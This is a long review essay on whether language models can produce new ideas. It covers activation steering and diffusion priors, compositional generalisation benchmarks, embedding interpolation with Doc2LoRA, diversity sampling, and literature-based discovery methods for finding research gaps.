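| | Two sets of real activations | Best diffusion model | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.99 |
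| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 2.60 | 5.93 | 6.91 |

The sparse autoencoders had the easier task, since they reconstructed real activations while the diffusion models started from noise. But the diffusion models were much larger. A low Fréchet distance is also weaker evidence than it seems. The Gaussian vectors of Finlayson and colleagues would score very well because they have the right mean and covariance by construction, but the language model treats them differently from real activations. In a more convincing test on the larger Llama model, Luo and colleagues mixed real activations half and half with noise, removed the noise with the diffusion model and let Llama continue from the result. Llama's prediction loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 when they used sparse autoencoder reconstructions.

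*On-manifold steering* uses the same procedure to repair a steered vector. It adds the steering vector to an activation, mixes the sum half and half with noise, and uses 20 denoising steps to return to $t = 0$. The noise obscures details that do not fit any natural activation, and the diffusion model replaces them with more typical ones. A strongly expressed property usually survives. Starting with more noise allows a larger correction but preserves less of the original vector.

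Luo and colleagues tested the repair on 500 sparse autoencoder directions and had a language model judge how fluent the text was and how strongly it expressed the concept. At the same fluency, text produced with the repair expressed the concept more strongly. In a separate test on positive sentiment, the repair helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical activation, and the results improved as the diffusion model received more training. Given the opening "as a young child," the model repeated that it was a very good student under ordinary steering. With the repair and even stronger steering, it wrote a normal sentence about a childhood fascination with a story.

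### Fluent but false

Fluency doesn't fully measure the damage from steering. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a model steered to talk like a pirate while answering a question about the Andromeda Galaxy. Its style changed fully at a steering strength of about 0.5. At 0.6, most of the facts were still right, but the size of the galaxy was wrong. At 1.0, many facts were wrong, and some quantities were given in nautical units such as knots. At 1.4, every factual claim was false, but the language model judging the answers still gave a high score because its instructions covered only coherence and pirate style.

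Goodfire does not know how steering damages factual recall. Retrieving a fact takes several layers, so a large added vector might disrupt a step that has little effect on grammar or style. One example about one galaxy is not enough to settle this, but it shows a gap in the evidence for on-manifold steering. Luo and colleagues measured fluency and the strength of the concept, so it is not known whether their repair also restores true answers.

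### Barren regions or poor routes

Unusual vectors may produce only familiar or broken behaviour, in which case outlying regions hold nothing usable. Training adjusts the weights only for activations that occur when the model reads text, so it never shaped how the later layers process vectors far from all of those activations. Changing activations strongly leads to repetition and false statements, and the model corrects even vectors inserted at random, so that it ends up processing them more like natural ones.

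But most of these failures come from pushing along a straight line, which may just be a poor way to explore. Wurgaft and colleagues got more natural outputs by following a curve through the days of the week. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, trained a network to steer in several small steps, each depending on the current activation $h$, the time $t$ and a verbal description $c$ of the desired concept:

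$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{N}\,v(h_k, t_k, c)$$

Here $N$ is the number of steps and $T$ controls the overall strength. The resulting paths bend sharply, so early steps point in quite different directions from later ones. On a benchmark that combines scores for concept, fluency and following instructions on a scale from 0 to 2, the method scored 1.015 in a small Gemma model for concepts not used in training. Taking a single step reduced this to 0.837, and asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.762. In a larger Gemma model, the method's advantage over prompting was only 0.02, but it remained fluent at high strengths while three older steering methods collapsed. In the small model, fluency fell to about 0.85 out of 2 at twice the maximum strength used in training.

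These results show that the failure of a straight push is only weak evidence that its destination is unusable. They do not show that unfamiliar regions contain anything new, because every destination was a concept people had already described, and the training rewarded vectors from which the model writes ordinary text. Soft prompts are better evidence that vectors outside the natural states can be useful, since they improve performance on real tasks. But they draw on skills already in the weights, and people chose the tasks.

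On-manifold steering cannot settle the matter either, because a prior fitted to existing activations favours what text has already visited. An ideal denoiser considers every activation in its training data and weights it by how common it is and how well it explains the noisy vector. Suppose a rare state is a million times less common than another state at distance $D$, measured after rescaling every coordinate to a variance of 1. If the true state is the rare one, half-and-half mixing with noise typically leaves odds in its favour of about

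$$10^{-6}\, e^{D^2/2}$$

This exceeds 1 once $D$ is greater than about 5.3, and two unrelated vectors with 4,096 such coordinates are typically about 90 apart. A rare but distinctive state can therefore survive if the network has learned it. A state that never occurred in the training data has a weight of zero, so it cannot survive however far it is from the others. Real diffusion models only approximate this ideal and may fill small gaps between training activations, but the repair would still tend to remove whatever made a state unprecedented.

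The same model could help locate such states. Luo and colleagues suggest that a high diffusion loss might flag unusual activations, and Finlayson and colleagues propose searching for new basins without starting from text. A basin found this way would be interesting only if the language model did something useful and checkable there, since a synthetic vector can lie in a basin without representing anything.

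## New combinations of known features

A model's state can be new even if every feature in it is familiar, as when the model processes a text about a left-handed beekeeper from Porto who repairs barometers. If models can combine features freely, learning the features separately is enough for them to write about things that no document describes. How well they do this depends on the kind of combination.

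### More combinations than text

There are $\binom{n}{k} = \frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}$ ways to choose $k$ features out of $n$. Suppose a model has 10,000 features that vary independently and trains on 15 trillion tokens, or 150 billion passages of 100 tokens each. If 20 features are active in each passage, a single passage contains $\binom{20}{k}$ combinations of size $k$:

| Features combined | Possible combinations | Average number of passages per combination |
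|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 × 10⁷ | 570,000 |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 1,000 |
| 4 | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 |
| 5 | 8.3 × 10¹⁷ | 0.003 |

The corpus can contain at most 0.3 percent of the combinations of five features, and ten times as much text would raise that limit to only 3 percent. Real features are not independent, so the same combinations recur and even some pairs are missing. Most of the missing combinations are probably of no interest, because five randomly chosen features are rarely closely related.

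If activations are sums of feature vectors, every missing combination has a definite position, like the missing words in the experiment by Korchinski and colleagues. But a model may be unable to compute that position or respond to it sensibly. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) found consistent evidence that networks represent information compositionally, while many earlier studies found that they generalise poorly to new combinations. The paper suggests that networks might build compositional representations only for combinations they have encountered. Word2vec shows how this is possible, since its vectors have a compositional structure but the trained program is a lookup table and cannot produce a vector for anything outside its vocabulary.

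### Skill-Mix

In 2023, Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal gave a theoretical reason to expect larger models to combine more skills. Their argument, as summarised in *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), assumes that each piece of text requires a random set of skills. If so, a model that gets better at predicting text must also get better at many combinations of skills, including combinations that never occurred in training.

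In a simplified calculation, a model that fails at each skill with a small probability $p$ fails at a text requiring $k$ skills with a probability of about $kp$. If making the model ten times larger halves $p$, the larger model can handle twice as many skills at the same failure rate. The theory predicts roughly this doubling. Its weak point is the assumption that texts combine random sets of skills, because if writers used only a few habitual combinations, a model could improve by learning those.

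Yu and colleagues tested the prediction with 101 language skills, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 topics, such as sewing and duelling. They drew $k$ skills and one topic at random and asked a model for a text of at most $k-1$ sentences that illustrated all the skills. GPT-4 graded the texts. The table gives the percentage of combinations for which at least one of three attempts got full marks. The stricter version removed 17 common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the text named.

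| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
| GPT-4, stricter version | 95 | 66 | 48 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | – |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 28 | 2 | 0 | – | – |

The researchers also estimated how many of GPT-4's successes could have come from its training data. If a sentence shows a given skill with probability $p_s$ and concerns a given topic with probability $p_t$, a corpus of $L$ sentences contains each combination about $p_s^k\, p_t L$ times. With $\alpha_k$ as the success rate, the share of successes that involve an unwritten combination is at least

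$$1 - \frac{p_s^k\, p_t L}{\alpha_k}$$

They estimate that $p_s$ is at most 0.0144, $p_t$ at most 0.0022 and $L$ at most 50 billion. With the stricter scores, at least 42 percent of the successes with five skills were new combinations, as were about 99 percent of those with six.

The figure for five skills depends heavily on the size of the training data. The estimates come from RedPajama, an open collection of text, and GPT-4's training data may have been larger. With ten times as many sentences, the formula gives no guarantee for five skills but still gives 88 percent for six. The formula also assumes that skills occur independently, which the researchers checked only for pairs. Even so, the result for six skills is good evidence that GPT-4 wrote texts with combinations that were not in its training data.

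Smaller models can learn to combine skills from examples. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) reports fine-tuning LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B on about 14,000 texts written by GPT-4. The texts that combined two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical skills. The models were then tested on combining other skills, such as logic and physical knowledge, which the texts had shown only one at a time. The success rate for combining three of these skills rose from 4 to 37 percent in LLaMA-2 and from 8 to 49 percent in Mistral. Fine-tuning LLaMA-2 on single-skill texts alone raised its rate to only 5 percent, so the gain came from practice in combining skills. Even after fine-tuning on all the texts, the success rate for combining five skills was only 2 percent.

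### Withholding combinations from training

Nobody can check everything a large model has read, so in the cleanest tests researchers train small models on data that leaves out certain combinations. Models can handle simple visual attributes very well in such tests. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained image generators on some combinations of colour and shape, with every colour and every shape included at least once. When trained on 75 percent of the combinations, the models drew all the others correctly. The number of different combinations mattered more than the number of images.

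Models do much worse when they have to apply one operation to the result of another. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply sequences of two to six functions to a string of letters. One group of models gave only the final string, and the other wrote out the result of every step. In one dataset, each function replaced letters according to a random table, so no two sequences had the same overall effect. On sequences withheld from training, the models that wrote out every step were almost perfect, while those that gave only the final string got every answer wrong.

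The direct models scored 70 percent or more on a second dataset, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero when the researchers made sure that no withheld sequence of functions resembled a training sequence in its overall effect. Some of the functions, such as sorting the letters and returning the most frequent one, give the same result in either order, so a model trained on one order can answer for the other without composing anything. A combination can therefore look new when its result is familiar, which is a problem for any claim that a model has reached an unwritten combination.

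Step-by-step models became less accurate as the positions of functions differed more between training and testing. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) found that models trained to imitate correct answers overfit frequent combinations, which can make them worse at new ones. Rewarding correct final outputs gave better results. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) measured how far internal representations in small transformers departed from a compositional structure. In experiments with added noise, this measure accounted for 73 percent of the variation in accuracy on new combinations.

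### Two facts in a row

The same difficulty appears when a model has to connect facts. A model asked for the capital of the country where an author was born must first retrieve the country and then the capital. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested large models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families on such questions without letting them write out their reasoning. When the facts were in the prompt, the models correctly answered at least 94 percent of questions with up to three steps. When they had to recall the facts from memory, they correctly answered 37 to 64 percent of questions with two steps and at most 12 percent with four, although they had learned every fact.

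Putting the facts in the prompt does not always help. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models from scratch with up to eight billion parameters and a trillion tokens. Each test prompt contained three people's birth years and stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. The models had to give the birth year of one of the second three. The largest transformers scored about 50 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. The much better results in *ImplicitHop* suggest that scale or further training can overcome the problem when the facts are in the prompt.

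A model may have the intermediate answer to a two-step question and still get the final answer wrong. According to earlier work summarised in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), models often retrieve the intermediate answer correctly, but their higher layers do not use it. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) studied questions whose intermediate entity appeared in no two-step training example. A standard transformer and a looped one, which runs its layers twice, both answered almost none of them correctly. Zhang and Chen then changed the loop so that the second pass received the intermediate entity as a token embedding. When trained only to predict answers, two of three versions reached almost perfect accuracy. When they were trained to predict every token, as language models are, their accuracy rose and then declined.

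One explanation is that a late-layer activation for "Portugal" differs in form from the "Portugal" input that earlier layers normally process. Converting it to a token embedding restores the familiar form, as does writing the word down. Adding feature vectors, as in the compositional argument, accounts for features that are present together, such as a colour and a shape, but it does not provide the computation needed to use one result as the input to the next step.

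Software around the model can supply the missing steps. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) describes a system in which a model writes programs that split a long task into pieces and send each piece to a fresh call of the model. After training on short tasks, this system did well on tasks 2 to 64 times longer, while the model on its own improved less. The researchers attribute this to each call receiving a familiar kind of input even when the whole task is new. A system can therefore produce a combination that nobody has written before without its activations having to enter an uncovered region.

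### Decoding the space between documents

Researchers can also explore the space directly by mixing the vectors of two documents and decoding the result. Standard text embeddings cannot be reliably turned back into text, so researchers usually describe a point between two papers using the nearest real papers. In *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (Mansuri, Zachariah and Kojaku, 2026), every point instead specifies a language model that people can question.

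The method uses Doc-to-LoRA, a network that reads a document and produces a small change to another model's weights. With this change loaded, the model answers questions as if the document were in its prompt. For each affected matrix $W$, the change is a product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + AB$$

Just before producing $A$ and $B$, the network has a compact description of the document, which Mansuri and colleagues use as its embedding $V$. For the model Qwen3 4B, $V$ consists of 147,456 numbers. The last step from $V$ to the matrices is linear, so for two documents with embeddings $V_1$ and $V_2$,

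$$f\big((1-\alpha)V_1 + \alpha V_2\big) = (1-\alpha)f(V_1) + \alpha f(V_2)$$

where $f$ gives the pair $(A, B)$. Mixing the embeddings is therefore the same as mixing the matrices. The result is well defined because Doc-to-LoRA always gives the same matrices for the same document. Ordinary fine-tuning starts from random numbers and can give different matrices each time, so a mixture would depend on the training run.

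The weight change itself is not linear, because it multiplies $A$ by $B$. At equal weight it becomes

$$\tfrac14\left(A_1B_1 + A_2B_2 + A_1B_2 + A_2B_1\right)$$

The last two terms belong to neither document, so the midpoint is a third model rather than an average of the two.

In a demonstration with Mistral 7B, the researchers mixed a recipe for cacio e pepe, a Roman pasta with cheese and pepper, with one for kake udon, Japanese noodles in broth. At equal weight, the model described "Kake Udon with Creamy Parmesan Sauce", in which a cheese sauce with mirin and soy coats the noodles. The original cheese was Pecorino Romano, not Parmesan, and neither original recipe contained the heavy cream in the new one. With a weight of 25 percent on the udon recipe, the model wrote a recipe for cacio e pepe, and with 75 percent it wrote one for kake udon with some butter in the broth. Each output comes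 from a single run in which the model always chose the most probable token, so the outputs do not show how much the recipes would vary.

### Physics fields and pairs of papers

In a more systematic test, researchers averaged the embeddings of up to 2,000 physics papers from the same field and asked the model to name the field from that average in two or three words. Over 28 fields and subfields, the answers' word overlap with the official names averaged 0.642 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen scored 0.499 when given the abstracts of 20 typical papers from each field. In a separate check, a panel of five language models accepted the label for 73.3 percent of 30 real groups and for none of the groups assembled from unrelated physics papers.

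A point with no coherent content can still receive a specific label. For the random groups, the model almost always produced "Quantum field theory" instead of indicating that the papers had little in common. The label also depended on the vector's length. As the researchers shortened the vector for one Wikipedia article, the label changed from "Citric acid cycle metabolism" to "Cellular respiration". Very short vectors led to generic answers like those the model gave with no document loaded, and very long ones led to unreadable output. A fluent answer is therefore weak evidence that a point has a meaning of its own.

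Mansuri and colleagues then took 50 pairs of papers from the same subtopic and 50 from different subtopics. For each pair, they generated an abstract at each of 13 mixing weights and used a separate embedding model to place it on a line from the first paper (0) to the second (1). For pairs from the same subtopic, the average position moved from 0.08 to 0.90 in step with the weight. When they instead put both papers in the prompt and specified the proportions in words, the abstracts stayed near the middle at all intermediate weights. The embedding thus controls the proportions better than the prompt does. But an average over 50 pairs would move smoothly even if each pair's abstracts jumped from one paper to the other at a different weight, as the recipes nearly did.

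In 99 of the 100 pairs, the equal-weight abstract was more similar to each paper than the papers were to each other. This rules out a copy of either paper, but the two papers' abstracts pasted together would probably pass the same test.

### Sampling for variety

Another use of the space is to get more varied answers from a model. In *Large Language Models as Innovators*, Bystroński, Hołysz and colleagues (2025) embedded existing ideas, took points near the midpoint between two of them, and converted each point into a vector that Mistral 7B received in place of a token. This vector is a soft prompt of length one, except that it is computed by a general-purpose network rather than learned by training on a task. The existing ideas came from LLM Discussion, a method in which several models with assigned roles brainstorm together, which also served as the baseline.

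On four creativity tests, average originality rose by only 0.001 to 0.012 points, for example from 4.148 to 4.160 on a test of finding unusual uses for everyday objects. The researchers call the gains modest and report that they rejected most of the generated ideas. They added an idea to the baseline's list only if its originality score was at least 4. On two of the tests the baseline averaged about 3.5, so this selection would have raised the average there wherever the ideas came from.

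The successor, *Continuous Context Sampling Allows Extending Diversity Boundaries of Large Language Models* (Bystroński, Han and colleagues, 2026), found much larger effects on NoveltyBench, a benchmark that counts how many substantially different answers a model gives to the same request. The table shows the results for 30 answers. Utility is the benchmark's combined score for variety and quality.

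| Method | Different answers | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the prompt | 6.79 | 0.79 |
| Asking for answers unlike the earlier ones | 13.31 | 2.71 |
| G2, which steers word choice toward variety | 13.60 | 4.33 |
| Random vectors | 16.50 | 3.73 |
| G2 first, then random vectors | 17.77 | 4.66 |

Random vectors gave about three more kinds of answer than the best baseline but lowered utility somewhat, and combining them with G2 improved both measures. A further test suggests that the gain does not come from exploring meaningful places between ideas. With 15 answers, points halfway between two earlier answers led to 6.3 different ones. The "interpolation" that worked well gave up to 9.7, but it used points six to ten times as far from the first idea as the second idea was. Adding random noise to the prompt's embedding gave about 10.7, and the result hardly changed when the noise was 2,000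 times as large as the natural spread of the embeddings, a size at which the original position has almost no influence.

The network that converts the points matters, because random vectors inserted directly into Mistral gave at most 6.7 different answers. Bystroński and colleagues suggest that the network may map extreme inputs back to vectors the model can use, or that the model may normalise their size, but they leave the mechanism open. They began by observing that a pancake recipe in the prompt makes a model write a different poem, and random vectors could work in a similar way. Their comparison on NoveltyBench does not include randomly chosen texts, so it cannot show whether the vectors lead to answers that no text would prompt. All the results also come from a single model.

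### A new idea or a fluent blend

One midpoint in the physics experiment was between "Statistical mechanics of learning from examples" and "Good quantum error-correcting codes exist". With the papers weighted about equally, the decoded abstract was a proposal to study how a quantum neural network learns quantum gates. Neither paper is about that, so it is a real combination. But quantum neural networks are an established research topic, and Qwen also wrote about them when given both papers in its prompt. The idea could therefore be reached without the vector, and much of it probably came from Qwen's existing knowledge.

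To show that a midpoint is a new idea, researchers would have to search for documents that already contain it, then check that the idea makes sense. The tests so far measure similarity to the sources and, for the sampling methods, variety and scores from automatic judges. They also follow straight lines, which can miss the meaningful states between two concepts if the representation is curved. Judging whether an idea is worth pursuing is even harder, because it requires a way to rank research ideas.

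On present evidence, text decoded from the midpoint between two ideas is a fluent blend that may occasionally be new. Such blends are still useful to someone looking for suggestions. To test whether the space itself contributes anything, researchers could compare the midpoint ideas with the best of an equal number of ideas from ordinary prompts, using judges who do not know which method produced each idea.

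## Searching for gaps in the scientific literature

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson used published papers, rather than an experiment, to propose fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers lose circulation in the cold. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* recounts that he worked by hand from the titles of two sets of papers. A few papers in the set on Raynaud's reported that patients have unusually viscous blood, and the other set reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a search tool for biomedical researchers, describes the connection as previously unrecognised and therapeutically useful.

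Swanson called such facts *undiscovered public knowledge*. Every piece has been published, but *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* explains that the people who work on one piece are unaware of those who work on the other. Nobody had written about fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome, but unlike a random pair, the two were linked by a chain of reported effects.

In *literature-based discovery*, the field that grew out of this work, a researcher starts with a concept C, such as a disease, finds concepts B that occur in papers with C, and then finds concepts A that occur with B but never with C. In *closed* discovery, the researcher already suspects a particular A and looks only for the B concepts that link it to C. *Open* discovery starts from C alone and produces far too many candidates. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature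 relationships* ranked everything indirectly related to Raynaud's syndrome, and fish oil came 1,025th by the number of shared relationships and 1,512th by a statistical measure of their relevance. Magnesium for migraine, another of Swanson's finds, came 166th and 458th. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* used only records from before 1986 and trained a classifier to discard unhelpful linking concepts. With a further filter on the type of concept, fish oil rose from 141st to 80th under one ranking rule and from 128th to 45th under another.

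### Word vectors for materials

Word vectors replace the separate links with a single similarity score. Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, trained word2vec on about 3.3 million abstracts. Word2vec represents chemical formulas and application words such as "thermoelectric" (able to turn heat into electricity) in the same way, so their vectors can be compared. Some formulas were close to "thermoelectric" even though no abstract mentioned them together, and the researchers treated these materials as predicted thermoelectrics.

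Word2vec learns two vectors for each word, one for predicting its neighbours and one for being predicted as a neighbour. The ranking uses the cosine similarity between a material's second vector and the first vector for "thermoelectric". A high score means the two words would be likely to occur together, even if they never have. This works because thousands of other words determine where a word's vector lies, which is also why analogies still worked after Korchinski and colleagues deleted the direct co-occurrences. The compound CsAgGa₂Se₄, for example, ranked third because of its association with "chalcogenide", "band gap" and "optoelectronic", which are also associated with known thermoelectrics. In effect, the score combines many of Swanson's A–B–C chains.

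To test the predictions, Tshitoyan and colleagues trained 18 sets of vectors, each using only abstracts published before a cutoff between 2001 and 2018. From each set they took the 50 highest-ranked materials that nobody had yet studied as thermoelectrics. Within five years, these materials were eight times as likely to have appeared in a thermoelectric study as a randomly chosen unstudied material. They were only three times as likely to appear as random materials with a band gap, which most thermoelectrics need. This second comparison is fairer, since a materials scientist would rule out materials without a band gap anyway.

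Three of the top five from the abstracts published before 2009 later entered the literature. CuGaTe₂, now one of the best thermoelectrics, appeared in 2012, and ReS₂ and CdIn₂Te₄ appeared eight or nine years after the vectors would first have put them in the top five. Nobody had studied the other two, HgZnTe and SmInO₃, by the time of the paper, and both contain toxic or expensive elements.

Anubhav Jain, one of the researchers, told Berkeley Lab that the method finds "things that people should study but haven't studied so far". The historical test measures what people went on to study, so a ranking that merely predicted fashions in materials science would also pass it. Comparing the ranking with physics calculations avoids this problem. The ten highest-ranked candidates with available calculations had an average calculated power factor (one component of thermoelectric performance) of 40.8,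 compared with 11.5 for all candidates and 17.0 for known thermoelectrics. This supports Jain's claim, although calculated power factors had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with measured ones.

### Hypotheses people are unlikely to reach

A prediction helps science more if researchers would have missed it than if they would soon have made it themselves. Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, therefore model the researchers along with the materials. They build a *hypergraph*, a network in which one edge can join any number of nodes. Each publication is an edge that joins its authors to the materials and properties it mentions. A random walk starts at a node, picks a publication that contains it, moves to another node in that publication and repeats. Walks rarely connect two literatures that share no scientists, so the frequency of walks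 between two nodes measures how easily people could connect them.

*Complementary artificial intelligence designed to augment human discovery* (2022) uses this measure to steer predictions with a coefficient $\beta$ between −1 and 1. Negative values favour what human experts would infer. Positive values favour hypotheses that are scientifically connected but socially disconnected, and at 1 the algorithm chooses the most alien hypotheses regardless of their scientific merit. The difficulty is finding an intermediate value that preserves scientific merit.

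### Idea atoms

*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of this kind for research on language models. A language model read 16,068 conference papers published between 2017 and 2025 and extracted about 82,000 short statements, each describing one technique or mechanism. The researchers left out experimental results because they wanted ideas that other work could reuse. They clustered the statements by text embedding into 273 *idea atoms*. One atom covers sparse autoencoders, and another covers the "reversal curse", in which models that have learned "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A". The average paper has 3.38 atoms.

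A small transformer learned to predict the atoms of a paper one after another, in random order. The *coherence* of a set $S$ of atoms $a_1, \dots, a_n$ is the average log probability it assigns to them:

$$C(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

If three atoms get probabilities of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.3, the coherence is −2.47. Giving all 273 atoms equal probability would result in −5.61. High coherence means the atoms look like the contents of a single paper.

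The *availability* score estimates whether existing researchers would be likely to propose the combination. Each author has a repertoire $R_i$, which consists of all the atoms in their papers. In training, the researchers repeatedly split a repertoire into a few atoms and the rest, and trained two networks, $\phi$ and $\psi$, to give the two parts of one person's repertoire similar vectors and parts of different people's repertoires dissimilar ones. The two parts never share an atom, so the networks have to learn which atoms tend to go together in one person's work. For a new combination, the score is

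$$A(S) = \operatorname{median}_{i \in \text{Top}_{10}(S)}\; \psi(R_i) \cdot \phi(S)$$

where $\text{Top}_{10}(S)$ contains the ten closest of 39,791 authors. Taking the median stops one generalist from making a combination look available. The broadest repertoire covers 145 of the 273 atoms.

Artiles and colleagues also tried random walks in the style of Sourati and Evans, but the walks were less discriminating here because researchers on language models publish so broadly that every atom is within two publications of every other.

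To rank combinations, they convert coherence and unavailability ($U = -A$) into standard deviations above or below the average, written $z_C$ and $z_U$, and combine them:

$$F_\beta(S) = (1-\beta)\,z_C(S) + \beta\,z_U(S)$$

$\beta$ ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, the combinations most like existing papers rank highest, and at 1, those farthest from what any group of authors does rank highest. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.7 for generating ideas, after a language model had judged the originality and coherence of ideas at different settings. The average coherence rating at 0.7 was 3.44, barely above the 3.32 for random combinations, and at 0.8 it was below the rating for random combinations.

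The availability score has some predictive value for individual researchers. The team trained a second version on papers from before 2025 and tested it on 2,779 authors who first appeared in the collection in 2025. Given some of an author's atoms, the model had to recognise a combination of three others that the author had used only in separate papers. It ranked this combination above another author's about 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When it had to recognise an actual paper by the author, the figure was 55 percent, so availability is at best a rough guide to what a particular person will write.

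### A test on the papers of 2025

The researchers used the same pre-2025 data to run a test like the one for thermoelectrics. The older papers yielded 191 atoms, which form 1,143,135 combinations of three. The researchers froze the atoms and both scores, selected the 10,000 highest-ranked combinations (0.875 percent) and checked how many occurred in the papers of 2025. Those papers contained 2,424 different combinations of exactly three atoms. Ranking by coherence alone found 762 of them, 35.9 times as many as the roughly 21 expected from a random selection.

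Nearly all of that success came from combinations that were already in the older papers:

| Combinations in 2025 papers | Number | Expected by chance | Found, coherence only | Found, $\beta = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same three atoms as an earlier paper | 299 | 2.6 | 299 | 259 |
| Only inside a larger earlier set | 714 | 6.2 | 434 | 154 |
| Strictly novel | 1,411 | 12.3 | 29 | 40 |
| All | 2,424 | 21.2 | 762 | 453 |

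For the strictly novel combinations, whose atoms had never occurred together in one paper, coherence alone did 2.35 times as well as chance, and giving unavailability a weight of 0.4 raised this to 3.24 times. Both results are clearly better than chance, but they differ by only 11 combinations, and 0.4 is one of eleven settings the researchers tried. Even at 0.4, one entry in 250 on the list matched a strictly novel combination.

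The setting used to generate ideas, $\beta = 0.7$, did worse. Its list contained only 10 of the 2,424 combinations, about half as many as a random selection would. The frozen test therefore provides no evidence for the sampler at this setting. It doesn't show the ideas are bad either, because combinations chosen for being unlikely to occur to anyone should seldom appear in next year's papers. Artiles and colleagues say the strongest validation would be to see whether such ideas become productive over a period of years.

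The test also counts only new combinations of existing atoms. The researchers dropped about 26 percent of the statements from 2025 papers because they matched no existing atom closely enough. The same threshold had excluded 20 percent of the older statements, so much of the 26 percent is probably noise, but some of it may be new concepts that no recombination could have produced.

### Three hundred ideas

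To compare the sampler with ordinary prompting, the team gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the full list of 273 atoms and asked for novel, feasible combinations. They asked each model for one combination 300 separate times, and also had it write a single list of 300. The sampler took the 300 highest-ranked of all 3,353,896 combinations. Claude then turned every method's combinations into written proposals.

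The *Vendi score* measures how many distinct ideas such a set contains. Two ideas have a similarity of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 if they share zero, one, two or three atoms. These numbers form a 300-by-300 matrix, and if $\lambda_i$ are its eigenvalues divided by 300, the score is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

It equals 1 if all the ideas are identical and 300 if no two share an atom.

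| Source of the combinations | Effective distinct ideas | Share two atoms with another idea | Human rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, separate requests | 56.5 | 96% | 4.03 |
| Gemini, separate requests | 97.4 | 94% | 3.68 |
| Gemini, one list | 182.7 | 94% | – |
| Claude, one list | 197.9 | 82% | – |
| Alien sampling | 225.2 | 51% | 4.03 |
| Random choice | 250.4 | 8% | 3.75 |

The models concentrate on a few subjects. When ideas were requested separately, sparse autoencoders appeared in 43 percent of Claude's and 26 percent of Gemini's. But most of the difference between 56.5 and 225.2 disappears when Claude can see its earlier answers, so asking for a list is a good first step for anyone who wants variety.

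Variety is also easy to get by choosing at random, so the case for the sampler depends on the quality of its proposals. Ten people with postgraduate degrees in the field each rated one proposal per method, and the sampler tied with Claude. The random combinations scored only 0.28 points lower and did slightly better than Gemini's. A likely reason is that Claude wrote all the proposals and writes well enough to make almost any three atoms sound like a plausible plan. Mansuri and colleagues saw something similar when their method gave confident labels to groups of unrelated papers.

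The differences between the methods were clearer when their ideas were carried out. An automated system ran small experiments on ten ideas from each method and wrote reports, which a language model then compared in pairs. On a scale where 1 is the best rank, the sampler's ideas averaged 0.633, Claude's 0.574, Gemini's 0.495 and the random ones 0.295. Two of the random ideas failed to produce a report. The sampler's advantage over random choice suggests that the coherence score is useful, but its lead over Claude is small given that each method had only ten ideas. The judging model agreed with individual experts 68 percent of the time, and pairs of experts agreed only 58 percent of the time, so rankings by either the model or the experts are uncertain. Tiptree, a company that sells research-discovery tools, funded the work, and two of its co-founders are among the authors.

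### A narrow range of research ideas

Models also concentrate on a few ideas in a way that counting atoms does not detect. For *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) collected 11,683 published papers from machine learning and the natural sciences and identified four to eight earlier works that probably inspired each one. They gave the titles and abstracts of those works to nine models and asked each for a new idea. A language model then classified every human and generated idea by the kind of gap it addressed and the kind of method it proposed.

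Of the human ideas, 12.1 percent aimed to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47.1 to 64.2 percent of the models' ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5.1 percent of human ideas and 22.5 to 38.7 percent of the models'. People more often explained a puzzling result, measured something or tested how an approach fails. The gaps from the larger of two open OpenAI models were no more varied than those from the smaller one.

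The prompt may account for part of the difference. The models received several papers and an instruction to find gaps across them, which favors ideas that connect the papers. The human researchers had no such instruction. Still, people with roughly the same starting point usually had ideas that took a different form. Someone using a model to find research topics would also probably give it a similar prompt.

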